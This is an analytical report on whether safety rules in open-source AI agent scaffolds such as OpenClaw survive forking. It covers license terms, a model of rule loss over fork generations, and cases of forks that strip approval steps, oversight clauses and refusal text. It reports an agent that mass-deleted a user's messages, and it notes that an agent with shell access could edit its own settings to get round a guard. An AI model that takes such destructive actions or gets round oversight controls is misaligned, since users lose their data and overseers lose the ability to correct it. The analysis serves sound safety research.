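# Whether Behavioral Constraints in Open-Source Agent Code Survive Forking

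## What a behavioral constraint in agent code is, and what a fork can do to it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. The model itself only takes in and produces text. A program called the agent scaffold gives it instructions, memory and tools, carries out the actions it requests, and calls it again until the task ends. Many scaffolds are open source, meaning their developers publish the code under a license that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. A copy that other people maintain separately is a fork, and the original project is its upstream.

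Developers also write rules of conduct, called behavioral constraints, into scaffolds. Some are instructions to the model, such as to ask before deleting anything. Others are code, such as a check that blocks a command until a person approves it. Anyone who can fork the program can delete these constraints. It is less clear how often forkers do so, and how much of the agent's good conduct depended on the deleted lines.

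OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. It came out in November 2025 and spread very fast, according to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. On January 30, 2026, it had 117,532 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 16,578 forks on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. The fork count overstates how many modified versions exist, because it includes every copy made with GitHub's fork button, even those that nobody goes on to change.

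### One run of an agent

Suppose a user asks the agent, over Telegram, to clear old newsletters out of an inbox. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes what happens next. The scaffold identifies which conversation the message belongs to, then assembles the system prompt from a base prompt inside the program, a list of "skills" (instruction files for particular jobs), text files in the user's workspace, and any settings for that run. It sends the system prompt to the model along with the user's message.

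The model usually runs on a company's servers. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, it either replies in plain text or outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular parameters. The tool call is still only text, and nothing has happened to the inbox yet.

The scaffold intercepts the request and can check it before running the tool. In OpenClaw, a plugin can register a function that runs before each tool call. If the function returns a block, the call does not go ahead, and lower-priority functions cannot lift the block. If nothing stops the request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or something ends the run early. OpenClaw's default time limit is 48 hours, so an agent can repeat the loop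 many times with nobody watching. Hermes Agent, a rival program from the company Nous Research, has the same basic structure. The company's *Agent Loop Internals* lists prompt assembly, model calls and tool execution among the core duties of the program's main component.

A rule in the assembled text can only work by changing what the model requests. The checking code runs between the request and the action, so a rule there still works when the model requests something it should not have.

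### Where a rule can sit

The first place a behavioral constraint can appear is the safety prompt, the part of the system prompt that tells the model what not to do or when to ask. In OpenClaw, this prompt is a few lines in a source file, so everyone who forks the code gets a copy.

The model also receives files that users can edit. *OpenClaw Sytem Prompts*, published by a user (Lazyb0x, 2026), reproduces a prompt that OpenClaw sent to a model in March 2026. One file in it, AGENTS.md, has its own safety list: keep private data private, ask before running destructive commands, and move things to the trash rather than erasing them. It ends with an invitation for the user to add more rules. Another file, SOUL.md, sets the agent's personality and a few boundaries, and permits the model to revise the file as long as it informs the user. Both the user and the agent can therefore change this layer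 without a fork.

Rules in the workspace files can also fail to reach a model in smaller ways. Sub-agents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a job, receive AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*. The scaffold also shortens any file above a default limit of 20,000 characters. A rule in the removed part is still on the disk, but the model never sees it unless it opens the file.

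Approval steps and deny lists come later in the loop, after the model has made its request. OpenClaw keeps them in the Gateway, a central process that also holds the user's passwords and keys, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. One detail suggests that the maintainers do not trust the prompt to do this job alone. The agent has a tool for changing OpenClaw's own settings, and that tool rejects any attempt to rewrite the two settings that govern shell commands. A similar rule also stands in the safety prompt as a request to the model. Here it is code. (As the documentation describes it, the protection covers that one tool. It is presumably no obstacle to an agent with free use of the shell, which could edit the settings file directly.)

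A sandbox confines whatever the agent runs to a closed-off part of the machine, so that even an approved command can reach only certain files or networks. The operating system or separate software such as Docker provides the isolation, and the scaffold only switches it on. The developers of Hermes rely almost entirely on this layer. Their security policy, as quoted in a comparison of the two programs by OpenClaw's maintainers, treats the operating system as the only real boundary against a hostile model.

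The other two layers are outside the scaffold. Safety training makes a model refuse or avoid certain actions no matter which program calls it, and the company that serves the model can screen requests or close an account.

| Layer | What it consists of | What a forker receives | What a forker can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | Text in the source code | All of it | Edit or delete it |
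| Workspace files (AGENTS.md, SOUL.md) | Text files on the user's machine | The default templates, without the user's edits | Edit or delete them, as any user can without forking |
| Approval steps and deny lists | Code and settings | The code and the default settings | Edit or delete them |
| Sandbox | Isolation by the operating system or other software | The code that switches it on | Leave it off |
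| Safety training | The model's parameters | Nothing | Choose another model, or retrain one with downloadable parameters |
| Provider's servers | Filters and account rules | Nothing | Choose another provider |

A forker can change the constraints in the first four rows with a text editor. To avoid those in the last two, a forker has to find another model or another company, and may lose some capability by switching.

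### OpenClaw's Safety section

Around the end of January 2026, a contributor, joshp123, proposed change #5445, which added a "Safety" section to OpenClaw's system prompt. It shipped in release 2026.2.1 at the start of February (OpenClaw, 2026). The section has three lines and fewer than eighty words.

The first line tells the model that it has no independent goals. It should not try to preserve or replicate itself, gather resources, seek power, or plan beyond what the user asked for. The second line puts safety and human oversight above finishing the task. The model should pause and ask when instructions conflict, and comply when someone tells it to stop or wants to audit it. The third line forbids the model to talk people into widening its access or switching off safeguards. It also forbids the model to copy itself or to change its system prompt, safety rules or tool policies "unless explicitly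 requested."

A person who asks an OpenClaw agent to produce a copy of OpenClaw without the Safety section has explicitly requested the change, so the exception in the third line, read literally, allows the agent to make it. This was probably deliberate. In the notes to the change, OpenClaw's *Agents*, the contributor says they narrowed the wording so that it would not interfere with normal work on code. A coding agent that refused to edit its own repository would hinder the people who develop it.

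The second line ends with a parenthetical acknowledgment, "Inspired by Anthropic's constitution." The constitution is a long document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should think and behave, including that they should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period. Anthropic released the text under CC0, a dedication to the public domain, so OpenClaw could borrow from it without giving credit. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and the result is part of the model, whereas OpenClaw sends its three lines to whichever model the user has picked. In Lazyb0x's capture that was MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

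Change #5445 came with automated tests, the small programs that developers run to catch mistakes. These tests build the prompt and look for seven strings in it, namely the heading and six fragments of the text. They do so for the full prompt and again for the shorter prompt that sub-agents get. No model takes part, so a pass means that the words are present and implies nothing about what a model does after reading them. (The contributor had not even run the tests before submitting them, because the program would not build at the time.)

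The tests don't fully check even the wording. One of the seven strings they look for is the credit to Anthropic, and none covers the clauses about complying with stop requests and never bypassing safeguards, so a fork could cut both clauses and still pass every test. The tests do guard well against accidents. If someone on the upstream project deletes the section while tidying up, a test fails and a reviewer notices. But a forker who wants the section gone will delete the tests too, since they are in the same repository.

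In the same change, the maintainers added a passage to the documentation that calls the guardrails in the system prompt advisory. For "hard enforcement" it points readers to tool policy, command approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted contacts. It then adds that "operators can disable these by design," where "these" refers to the hard controls and an operator is whoever runs the agent. That sentence was still in the copy of OpenClaw's *System prompt* packaged with release 2026.5.7. By July it said instead that operators can disable "prompt guardrails" by design, which refers to the text in the system prompt.

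Both versions appear to be true, though "disable" is too strong a word for the hard controls because they are off by default. In August 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote, in a list of things they do not claim for the program, that sandboxing and command approvals are off until the operator turns them on. A default installation therefore relies largely on the model's own training and some advice in the prompt to protect the user's files from a bad shell command. A fork that deletes the advice removes less protection than it might seem to, as does one that deletes the approval code, which many users never switched on.

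There is good evidence that the program kept its Safety section until at least July. The March capture by Lazyb0x contains the section's three lines word for word, and the documentation listed the section in May and again in July. Version 2.0 was released on August 30, and *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes it as an update to every part of the program, made up of more than 16,000 separate contributions. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) is later still. The July documentation predates both releases, so it is weak evidence about the current text. Even so, the lines are probably still there, because the section had already lasted through five months of very frequent releases by July.

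### Forks, rewrites and licenses

A fork begins as an exact copy of its upstream at one moment and gets upstream's later changes only if its owner merges them. A fork can therefore lack a constraint that nobody removed. The 16,578 forks that GitHub counted on January 30 date from before the release with the Safety section, so any whose owner never merged later changes would lack that section today.

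A rewrite is a new program that copies the design of an existing one without copying most of its code. A fork keeps the original's constraints until someone removes them, but a rewrite has them only if someone writes them in again. Copyright protects code and text as written but not the ideas behind them, so the original's license does little to restrict a real rewrite.

The license on the original code determines which edits in a fork have legal consequences. Open-source licenses are broadly either permissive or copyleft. Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow nearly any change, including use in a closed commercial product, and mainly require that certain notices stay in place. Copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, also let people change the program freely, but anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code under the same license. The AGPL extends this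 duty to people who only let others use the modified program over a network. Courts have enforced copyleft terms. These terms keep the source available but don't restrict what the code does, so a forker may remove every safety rule from a GPL program as long as those who receive the result can get the source. That requirement has some value because it lets them inspect the deletion.

Ethical-source licenses try to go further by forbidding uses that the author considers harmful. The Hippocratic License, for example, prohibits using the software to violate human rights. These licenses don't meet the usual standard for open-source licenses, the Open Source Definition, which is a list of ten criteria maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative. The fifth criterion rules out discrimination against any person or group, and the sixth rules out restrictions on fields of endeavor, such as business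 or genetic research. Neither criterion has an exception for bad people or bad purposes.

Developers can still put constraints into an open-source program, because the definition governs only licenses. OpenClaw's maintainers can add as many safety rules as they like, but they will have difficulty making forks keep them. Under the third criterion, a license must permit modified versions, which leaves very little room for a term requiring forkers to keep the Safety section.

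OpenClaw's license makes no such attempt. OpenClaw's maintainers state that the whole product is under the MIT license, with no separate enterprise edition on other terms. The license's only condition is that all copies or substantial portions of the software include the copyright notice and the permission text. So a forker may delete the line about human oversight but must keep the copyright notice. Someone who alters the program and runs it privately, without distributing copies, doesn't have to keep the notice.

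### Three meanings of "survive"

A constraint can survive forking in three senses. The rule may still be in the code, which anyone can check by comparing files. It may still change what the agent does, which can only be shown with evidence from experiments or at least from incidents. And it may still be legally binding, which depends on the license and, in a dispute, on a court. A single rule in a fork can survive in some of these senses and not others, and a rule in the original program can likewise be present in the code without affecting behavior or being legally binding.

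An agent can break a rule that is still in its code. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, recounted in late February 2026 how OpenClaw had suddenly started mass-deleting her messages. Nobody had forked the code or deleted a line of it, and if she was running release 2026.2.1 or later with the standard prompt, that prompt included an instruction to put human oversight ahead of finishing the task.

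A constraint can also disappear from the code while the behavior remains. If a fork's owner deletes the three lines of the Safety section but keeps using Claude as the model, the agent may well behave as before, because Anthropic trained Claude on a much longer document to much the same effect. How well safety training holds up inside an agent has to be tested by experiment. Someone comparing the two programs' files would report that the constraint had disappeared, but a user might notice no difference until the owner switched to another model.

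A constraint can remain legally binding even after a fork removes it from the code and the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent's ethical-source license prohibits surveillance of dissidents, and its code blocks that use. A police contractor forks the agent, removes the block and uses the agent to surveil dissidents. The contractor is still in breach of the license, and the author could sue if they found out.

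## Theoretical reasons to expect constraints to be lost or to last

Lawyers and programmers were arguing about removable rules in software long before AI agents existed. In *The Limits in Open Code* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig considered whether a government could control what people do online by telling programmers what to write, instead of regulating users directly. He thought this would work far better on closed code than on open code. The idea drew on a view many people already accepted, that software regulates its users much as laws do. For instance, a browser that gives people a choice about cookies leaves them more privacy than one that doesn't.

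### The case for loss

Anyone who can read an open program's source can find a control built into it, and anyone who dislikes that part "can simply substitute another." Users of a closed program can do neither without reverse-engineering it. A rule in closed code therefore applies to nearly everyone who runs the program, while a rule in open code applies only to users who don't mind it or never look for it.

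Lessig's example is a request from the French government, which wanted to be able to decrypt traffic protected by SSL, the protocol that then secured web connections. It asked Netscape, which had developed SSL, to make the change. Netscape had turned its browser over to an open-source project, Mozilla, and reportedly replied that there was very little it could do. Even if it had built a French version of SSL into the browser, users could have swapped in another one. (The example isn't a clean one. As Lessig says in a footnote, SSL was also an open standard, which Netscape didn't control in any case.)

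The developers of an agent are in a weaker position than the French government, because a government can punish people for running the wrong version and OpenClaw's maintainers can't. Their Safety section is also much easier to remove than an encryption routine because it is three lines of English.

But Lessig did not expect open code to shed every rule. He distinguished coordinating standards, which make an activity possible, from regulating standards, which restrict what people do within it. Driving on the right is a coordinating standard that hardly anyone wants to break, while a speed limit is a regulating standard that many people do. In the essay's abstract, Lessig describes the difference as whether people would ordinarily have "a persistent desire to evade" the rule. In an agent scaffold, the tool-call format is a coordinating standard, and a fork that changed it carelessly would stop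 working. Behavioral constraints are mostly regulating standards, so by Lessig's argument they are the part of the program at risk of being lost.

Lessig argued that open code makes a rule easier to escape, not that people will necessarily escape it. Governments can still regulate people who use open code if something around the code changes. His example was digital certificates, which prove who someone is online. If most people carried them, governments would gain power over the internet whether or not the certificate software was open. *Code version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) has a chapter on the limits of open code.

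Closed code has become easier to modify since then. *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* (Gingerich, 2026) describes a growing number of reports of people getting into devices whose makers had locked them, nearly always with help from a language model. Owners of the Zyxel XS1930 network switch once had to modify the hardware to replace its software, but can now do it in a couple of minutes from the switch's own web page. If this continues, rules built into closed code will be less durable than Lessig assumed, though removing them will still take reverse engineering, which an open agent does not require.

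Lessig saw the loss of control partly as a gain, because it limits what a government can do. The free-software movement goes further and treats users' ability to remove constraints as the reason for having the license. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, the movement's founder, Richard Stallman, lists four freedoms users need: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on exact copies, and to pass on changed ones. He writes that a free program lets people make it do what they want "(or cease to do something you dislike)." On this view, a license that prevented people from deleting a rule would be defective.

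Stallman's movement also explains how removal protects people who can't program. According to the GNU Project's *Ubuntu Spyware*, when programmers find malicious code in a free program, they usually release a corrected fork. The community moves to the fork, and "most users don't have to move a muscle." Fear of losing everyone to a fork also deters most developers from adding such code. Both effects work equally well against an approval step, because the process removes whatever enough users dislike, and some will dislike being asked for permission dozens of times a day.

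Free-software advocates need not object to safety rules in agents. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman opposes licenses that forbid particular uses. He compares them to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write, and says that "software developers should not exercise such power over what users do." He also says developers may decide which functions to write and need not build features that lend themselves to things they disapprove of. This standard would allow OpenClaw's Safety section but not a license term requiring every fork to keep it.

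### The case for lasting

Most people who run an agent will never edit its code, and many will never open its settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in to an option with people who had to opt out. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. The effects varied widely, with 46 of the 58 significantly positive, ten not significant and two significantly negative. A later review of the evidence in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites policy studies in which making donation the default did not increase donations.

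Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults have a stronger effect when people see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A safety default in an agent probably benefits from both, since users can assume that the developers know what is dangerous, though the developers may know less than users think. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, describes an informal study in which several hundred people sent in their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5 percent had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and users whom Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason for this. It was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes as a placeholder, and nobody had told him the real values.

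Spool found that one group, programmers and designers, did change their settings. They had often changed more than 40 percent of them, and some had changed 80 percent. This evidence is old and informal, but it points to a weakness in the argument from defaults, because the people who fork software are programmers.

Defaults therefore do little to stop a forker from deleting a rule, and a lot to keep the fork's users on whatever the forker ships. If the forker keeps the approval step switched on, most users of the fork will probably keep it too. If the forker removes it, most of them will run without it and may never learn that it existed. Stallman's side has met this problem from the other direction. Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, for a time sent users' searches of their own files to its developer's servers unless they turned the feature off. The GNU Project conceded that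 many people would leave it on because "it doesn't occur to them" to do anything about it. (Ubuntu has had the feature off by default since version 16.04.)

Unlike Word's defaults, an agent's request for approval interrupts people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users increasingly let it run without manual approval as they gained experience. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, 20.6 percent of survey respondents reported approving them by default. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. The study also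 cites a 93 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a default that people face many times a day is less stable than one they never notice.

The upstream developer eventually changed this default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check, rather than the user, would review actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. In Anthropic's testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. If that is also true in ordinary use, a program that preserved the rule by keeping the old approval step would have less protection.

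The effort of merging upstream's changes also gives forkers themselves a reason to keep constraints. Git, the usual tool for these merges, compares the fork and upstream with their last common ancestor. It keeps a change that only one side has made to a passage, but if both sides have changed the passage, it stops and a person has to decide. Any change a fork makes to upstream's code may therefore stop a future merge, so an owner who wants easy merges has a reason to leave alone whatever doesn't need changing.

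How much this protects a constraint depends on where the constraint sits. Deleting three lines of a system prompt causes a merge conflict only if upstream later edits those lines or the ones next to them. Otherwise Git preserves the deletion through every merge, as it would any other change. Approval code is likely to be harder to remove, because it connects to the settings, the chat interface and the part of the scaffold that runs tools, and upstream may edit any of these. But a forker can avoid most of that work by leaving the code in place and switching it off.

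Deleting a rule can make later merges harder, but that is a reason to keep it only for people who intend to merge, and few do. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) looked for hard forks on GitHub, meaning forks that have become separate lines of development. They found 15,306 among 47 million forks, or about one in three thousand. Many of the 18 maintainers they interviewed wanted to stay in touch with the other project, and the owner of one fork with more than 1,500 changes of its own still relied on upstream's improvements. Yet among hard forks whose upstream was active, only 16.18 percent had ever merged anything in either direction. One owner said the two programs had diverged too far for anything beyond minor updates. The study predates coding agents, which have presumably made merging easier and so weakened this reason to keep a rule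 even for the forks that do merge.

Why people fork also matters. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research that found six common motives: technical needs that upstream doesn't meet, governance disputes, the end of the original project, commercial versions, legal problems and personal quarrels. More than half of their own interviewees had meant to contribute to the original project but continued separately after obstacles such as slow replies or rejected changes. Removing a safety rule could count as a technical need, but nothing in the list suggests that it is a common one. Most forkers probably have no opinion about the rule and leave it in place because they are working on something else.

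### A prediction about whom the rule protects

Some constraints protect the forker. An instruction to ask before erasing files protects the files of whoever runs the agent, so most people have little reason to remove it. There is more reason to remove a rule against sending unsolicited messages to strangers, because it restricts the person running the agent and mainly protects others.

*Prediction:* constraints that protect the person running an agent should outlast constraints that protect third parties.

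This is a deduction from the arguments above, and evidence from forks could prove it wrong. A researcher could test it by taking an upstream program that contains both sorts of rule, collecting forks that their owners have modified, and comparing how often each sort is missing. The rules should be alike in other respects, so the researcher should compare a line of prompt text with another line of prompt text, not with a block of code. The comparison must exclude forks that began before a rule existed, since their owners never had a chance to remove it.

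A rival explanation is that people delete whatever annoys them. An approval step protects its user but is a daily nuisance. OpenClaw's instruction not to seek power or copy itself protects everybody else, and an ordinary user may go a year without noticing it. If annoyance drives deletion, forks will drop the approval step and keep the instruction about power, the reverse of what self-interest predicts. *Let the Agent Do It?* offers some evidence for both explanations. Practitioners looked harder at requests that carried more risk or came up in unfamiliar settings, which fits self-interest, but some of them skipped the checks when there were too many, which fits annoyance.

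### Counting the survivors

Suppose each new fork of a program keeps a given rule with probability *p*, and nobody restores a lost rule. A fork of the original has the rule with probability *p*. A fork of that fork has it with probability *p* × *p*, because both forkers must have kept it. After *n* generations, the expected share of lineages that still have the rule is *p* to the power *n*. The figures in this table are invented.

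| Chance that one fork keeps the rule | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Small differences in *p* compound over generations. If the prediction above is right and self-protective rules have a *p* of 0.99 while rules for third parties have 0.80, their survival rates after ten generations would be about 90% and 11%. Survival will also be more uneven across real lineages than the table suggests, because forks share ancestors. If an early fork drops a rule and then becomes popular with other forkers, all of its descendants start without it.

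The share of forks that keep a rule is only one measure of whether the rule survives, and often a poor one. Zhou and colleagues found that the vast majority of GitHub forks show no activity after the copy, and only 0.2 percent have three or more stars. An untouched copy keeps every rule it started with, so counting all of OpenClaw's January forks would make almost any rule in the program at the time look durable.

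In another invented case, 1,000 forks are made directly from one program, and 100,000 people use them. Ten forks drop the rule and 990 keep it. One fork has 70,000 users, and the other 30,000 users are spread evenly over the remaining 999 forks.

| What is counted | If the popular fork kept the rule | If the popular fork dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Forks with the rule | 99% | 99% |
| Users with the rule | 99.7% | 30% |
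| Is there a fork without the rule? | Yes | Yes |

The rule survived in both cases if we count forks. If we count users, it survived in one case and was widely lost in the other. If even a single unconstrained copy is a concern, the rule failed in both cases.

That last result is very hard to avoid. If each of 1,000 forkers independently keeps the rule with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Even if forkers were more careful and the probability rose to 0.999, the chance that every fork keeps the rule would be only about 37 percent, and another thousand forks would cut it to about 14 percent.

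### Accidents and misuse

Which of these counts matters depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to prevent accidents among users who want it to work, such as the mass deletion of messages that Summer Yue described, the right measure is the share of users. An obscure fork without the rule does little harm because few people run it. There are fairly strong reasons to expect such rules to last, since users tend to keep the forker's default settings and the forker usually wants the protection too.

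If the rule is meant to stop determined misuse, the share of users who keep it hardly matters, because a misuser needs only one unconstrained copy and can make one if they can't find it. Stallman objects to a license condition against torture on similar grounds. "A state that wants to carry out torture will ignore the license," he writes, because enforcing a license depends on the state. His objection applies even more strongly to a rule in the code, which a torturer can remove by deleting some text, without having to ignore a legal claim. Defaults and the work of merging upstream changes won't stop someone who forked the program to remove the rule.

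Lessig's example concerns people who want to remove a control, while the research on defaults largely concerns people with no strong preference, so both can apply to the same program. A developer who adds an approval step to prevent accidental deletions can reasonably hope that it will survive many forks. If the same developer adds a line of prompt text to stop criminals from using the agent, they should expect the first criminal who reads the file to remove it.

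Many people fall between the willing user and the determined misuser. Some would misuse an agent if it took one click but wouldn't bother to edit the source, so a well-packaged fork with the rules already removed makes them more likely to do it. Others mean no harm but don't care whether their agent floods strangers with messages. They won't look for a fork that lacks a rule against this, but they won't miss the rule if the fork they choose has dropped it. Whether strangers are protected from their agents therefore depends mostly on what the maintainers of a few popular forks decide to ship.

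## What forks of agent programs did with the constraints

Some people who forked agent programs deleted the constraints and advertised the fact, others added stricter controls, and at least one seems to have changed little besides the program's name. Nobody has counted how common each outcome is, so most of the evidence is from single cases.

Many of these cases are not forks in the strict sense. In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw that appeared within three months of its breakthrough. The most prominent early ones were rewrites in Python, Rust, Go and TypeScript. Four of them, Nanobot, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and NanoClaw, together had about 124,500 GitHub stars by late April 2026. A rewrite contains only the rules its developers put in, so a rule's absence from one is weaker evidence that anybody objected to it than its deletion from a fork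 would be.

### Forks that advertise removal

YoloClaw is a fork of OpenClaw that describes itself as educational. Its maker removed the approval steps, deny lists and content checks, and rewrote SOUL.md, the personality file, as its opposite. These changes don't affect the model's own safety training, so a user who picks a cautious model may still get refusals.

YoloClaw shows that one person can strip an agent of its controls, but it is poor evidence about ordinary forkers because its purpose was to remove the controls. It is not among the eleven derivatives that Li and colleagues list individually, so it probably has few users compared with the large rewrites.

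A second case, free-code, is a modified version of Claude Code, which is proprietary. Claude Code's source became public by accident on March 31, 2026, because Anthropic had published a package containing a source map, a file that links a finished program back to the code its developers wrote. The developer paoloanzn published the modified version, and win4r published a further copy, *free-code*, acknowledging that the original source is Anthropic's property. Users of free-code therefore lack the permission that an open-source license would have given them, but once the source was public, people could delete its rules as easily as OpenClaw's.

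The fork removes telemetry, the usage and crash reports that the program sends to its developer. It also removes security settings that Anthropic's servers send out and safety text that the program adds to the model's instructions, including rules for refusing some kinds of request and passages about "cyber risk." It turns on more than 45 experimental features. According to win4r, the model's own safety training still applies. The program still needs an Anthropic account or key, so it depends on the company's servers.

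win4r's list of removals does not include the approval step. One of the experimental features even adds a classifier to help decide which shell commands to permit. As far as the list goes, then, the fork dropped rules that mainly protect other people, such as the targets of a cyberattack, and kept the one that protects the user's own files. That fits the prediction that self-protective constraints last longer. It isn't a strong confirmation, because Claude Code already lets its users run without manual approval, and a forker who disliked the requests had no need to delete the code behind them.

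win4r's copy also illustrates how a deletion passes down a line of forks. It descends from paoloanzn's version and started without the safety text. win4r published it as a separate repository because of limits that GitHub places on fork networks, so a count based on GitHub's list of forks would presumably miss it. There is a further copy on IPFS, a distributed storage network, in case of a takedown. How many people use any of these copies is hard to establish, partly because the fork no longer reports usage to anyone.

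Another developer kept the kind of text that free-code removes. *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party Rust kit for building agents on Claude, contains a prompt labeled in its source code as the actual Claude Code system prompt. Near the top is an instruction to help with authorized security testing but refuse destructive techniques, mass targeting and attacks on software supply chains. The developer presumably wanted agents that behave like Claude Code and kept the safety rule because it came with the prompt, which is one way such a rule can survive copying.

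### What ZeroClaw kept

ZeroClaw, the Rust rewrite, allows a closer comparison. Li and colleagues date its repository to February 13, 2026. The line about the Safety section in OpenClaw's documentation dates to January 31, according to the documentation's version history, so ZeroClaw's developers could have read that section before they published anything.

*System Prompt Construction* (Vyahhi, 2026), a wiki page last edited on February 19, reproduces the five safety rules that ZeroClaw sent to the model. Four of them closely follow the safety list in OpenClaw's early default workspace file, *AGENTS.md*, including the remark that "recoverable beats gone forever." The other, which forbids the model to bypass oversight or approval mechanisms, resembles one clause of OpenClaw's Safety section, but ZeroClaw's text has no counterpart to the rest of that section. A later version, *zeroclawlabs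 0.6.9*, changed the five rules again.

| Rule | OpenClaw's early AGENTS.md | OpenClaw's Safety section | ZeroClaw, February 2026 | ZeroClaw 0.6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't leak private data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask before destructive commands | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except at full autonomy |
| Prefer the trash to permanent deletion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask when in doubt | Yes | Only if instructions conflict | Yes, before acting externally | No |
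| Don't bypass oversight or safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, except at full autonomy |
| Comply with requests to stop | No | Yes | No | No |
| Don't seek power, self-preservation or replication | No | Yes | No | No |
| Don't manipulate people to gain access | No | Yes | No | No |

The rules carried over to ZeroClaw mostly protect the person running the agent, while the missing rules mostly protect other people. This again fits the prediction about self-interest. Annoyance can't explain the difference, because a rule against power-seeking doesn't interrupt anyone's work. But ZeroClaw's developers may simply have copied the list in AGENTS.md because it was short and concrete, without ever considering the Safety section. The texts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

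The workspace files carried over more completely. Vyahhi explains that ZeroClaw by default loads AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and the other files in OpenClaw's format and puts them into the prompt. A user who moves from OpenClaw to ZeroClaw can therefore keep the old files, including any rules added by hand. OpenClaw's Safety section doesn't move with them because it is in OpenClaw's source code.

But ZeroClaw's prompt also gained text that discourages refusals. If the user has connected hardware such as an Arduino board, the prompt includes a statement that the model's hardware tools are authorized and an instruction to "NOT refuse or invent security excuses." Vyahhi describes the aim as stopping the model from refusing legitimate requests. This aim is reasonable, but someone comparing only the two programs' safety headings would miss the passage.

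In version 0.6.9, the rules depend on the autonomy level the user chooses. At the supervised level, the prompt still tells the model to ask before destructive commands. It also tells the model to attempt actions and "let the runtime enforce restrictions." The runtime is the part of the program that checks and carries out tool calls. At full autonomy, the prompt omits the rules about asking and about oversight. According to a comment in the source, this is meant to make the model run tools directly "without simulating approval." Otherwise, the model might ask for permission in its reply even though the program isn't waiting for approval.

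Dropping the question makes sense when the user has chosen full autonomy. Dropping the rule about oversight is harder to justify, because some oversight remains. According to ZeroClaw's *The security model*, the operating-system sandbox and the lists of forbidden paths and commands still apply at full autonomy. The prompt can still include a summary of such limits so that the model can take them into account when planning, but it no longer includes the instruction not to bypass them.

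ZeroClaw's defaults are stricter than its prompt suggests. At the default supervised level, it runs low-risk operations, asks the user about medium-risk ones and blocks high-risk ones. It also confines file access to the workspace and uses whatever sandbox the operating system provides. OpenClaw leaves both sandboxing and command approvals off by default. If the documentation of both programs is accurate, ZeroClaw gives a new user more protection from a bad command than OpenClaw does, even though ZeroClaw's prompt has fewer sentences about safety.

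OpenClaw has also loosened its own practical rules. An earlier default file forbade leaking private data ("Ever") and required the model to ask before running destructive commands. In the later version, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the model should not share private data with people or services "the user didn't ask for," and should confirm destructive actions the user didn't request. It may freely send messages, emails and posts the user has asked for. The list no longer includes the general instruction to ask when in doubt.

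The new wording is probably better, because asking users to confirm something they have just requested is tiresome and teaches them to agree without reading. But the change makes it harder to measure what forks lose. ZeroClaw 0.6.9, a rewrite of OpenClaw, still has the early flat ban on leaking private data that OpenClaw has since changed. A researcher who compared an old fork with today's upstream could easily mistake upstream's edits for the forker's.

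### Derivatives that added controls

Several derivatives of OpenClaw added security. Li and colleagues rate agent programs on a scale that includes S2 (reactive security that depends largely on the user's settings), S3 (controls built into the framework) and S4 (enterprise-level controls). They rate OpenClaw S2. TrustClaw reaches S3 by adding sandboxed execution and OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access to an account. ClawPro, Tencent's version for business customers, reaches S4 with features such as role-based access rights. Li and colleagues conclude that developers of derivatives concentrated on the areas where OpenClaw is most limited, which are security, how the agent runs and where it runs.

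The evidence for this is thinner than the count of more than 50 derivatives implies. Of the eleven that the survey lists individually, only three have a higher security rating than OpenClaw. ZeroClaw earns its rating for memory safety, which prevents a class of programming errors that attackers exploit but doesn't limit what the agent may do. The other two, TrustClaw and ClawPro, are closed source, and Li and colleagues rated closed-source programs from documentation and feature lists. The survey also describes the business versions as uniformly moving toward enterprise-grade security, but its entries for QClaw, MaxClaw and Kimi Claw mention only things like WeChat integration and a focus on the Chinese market.

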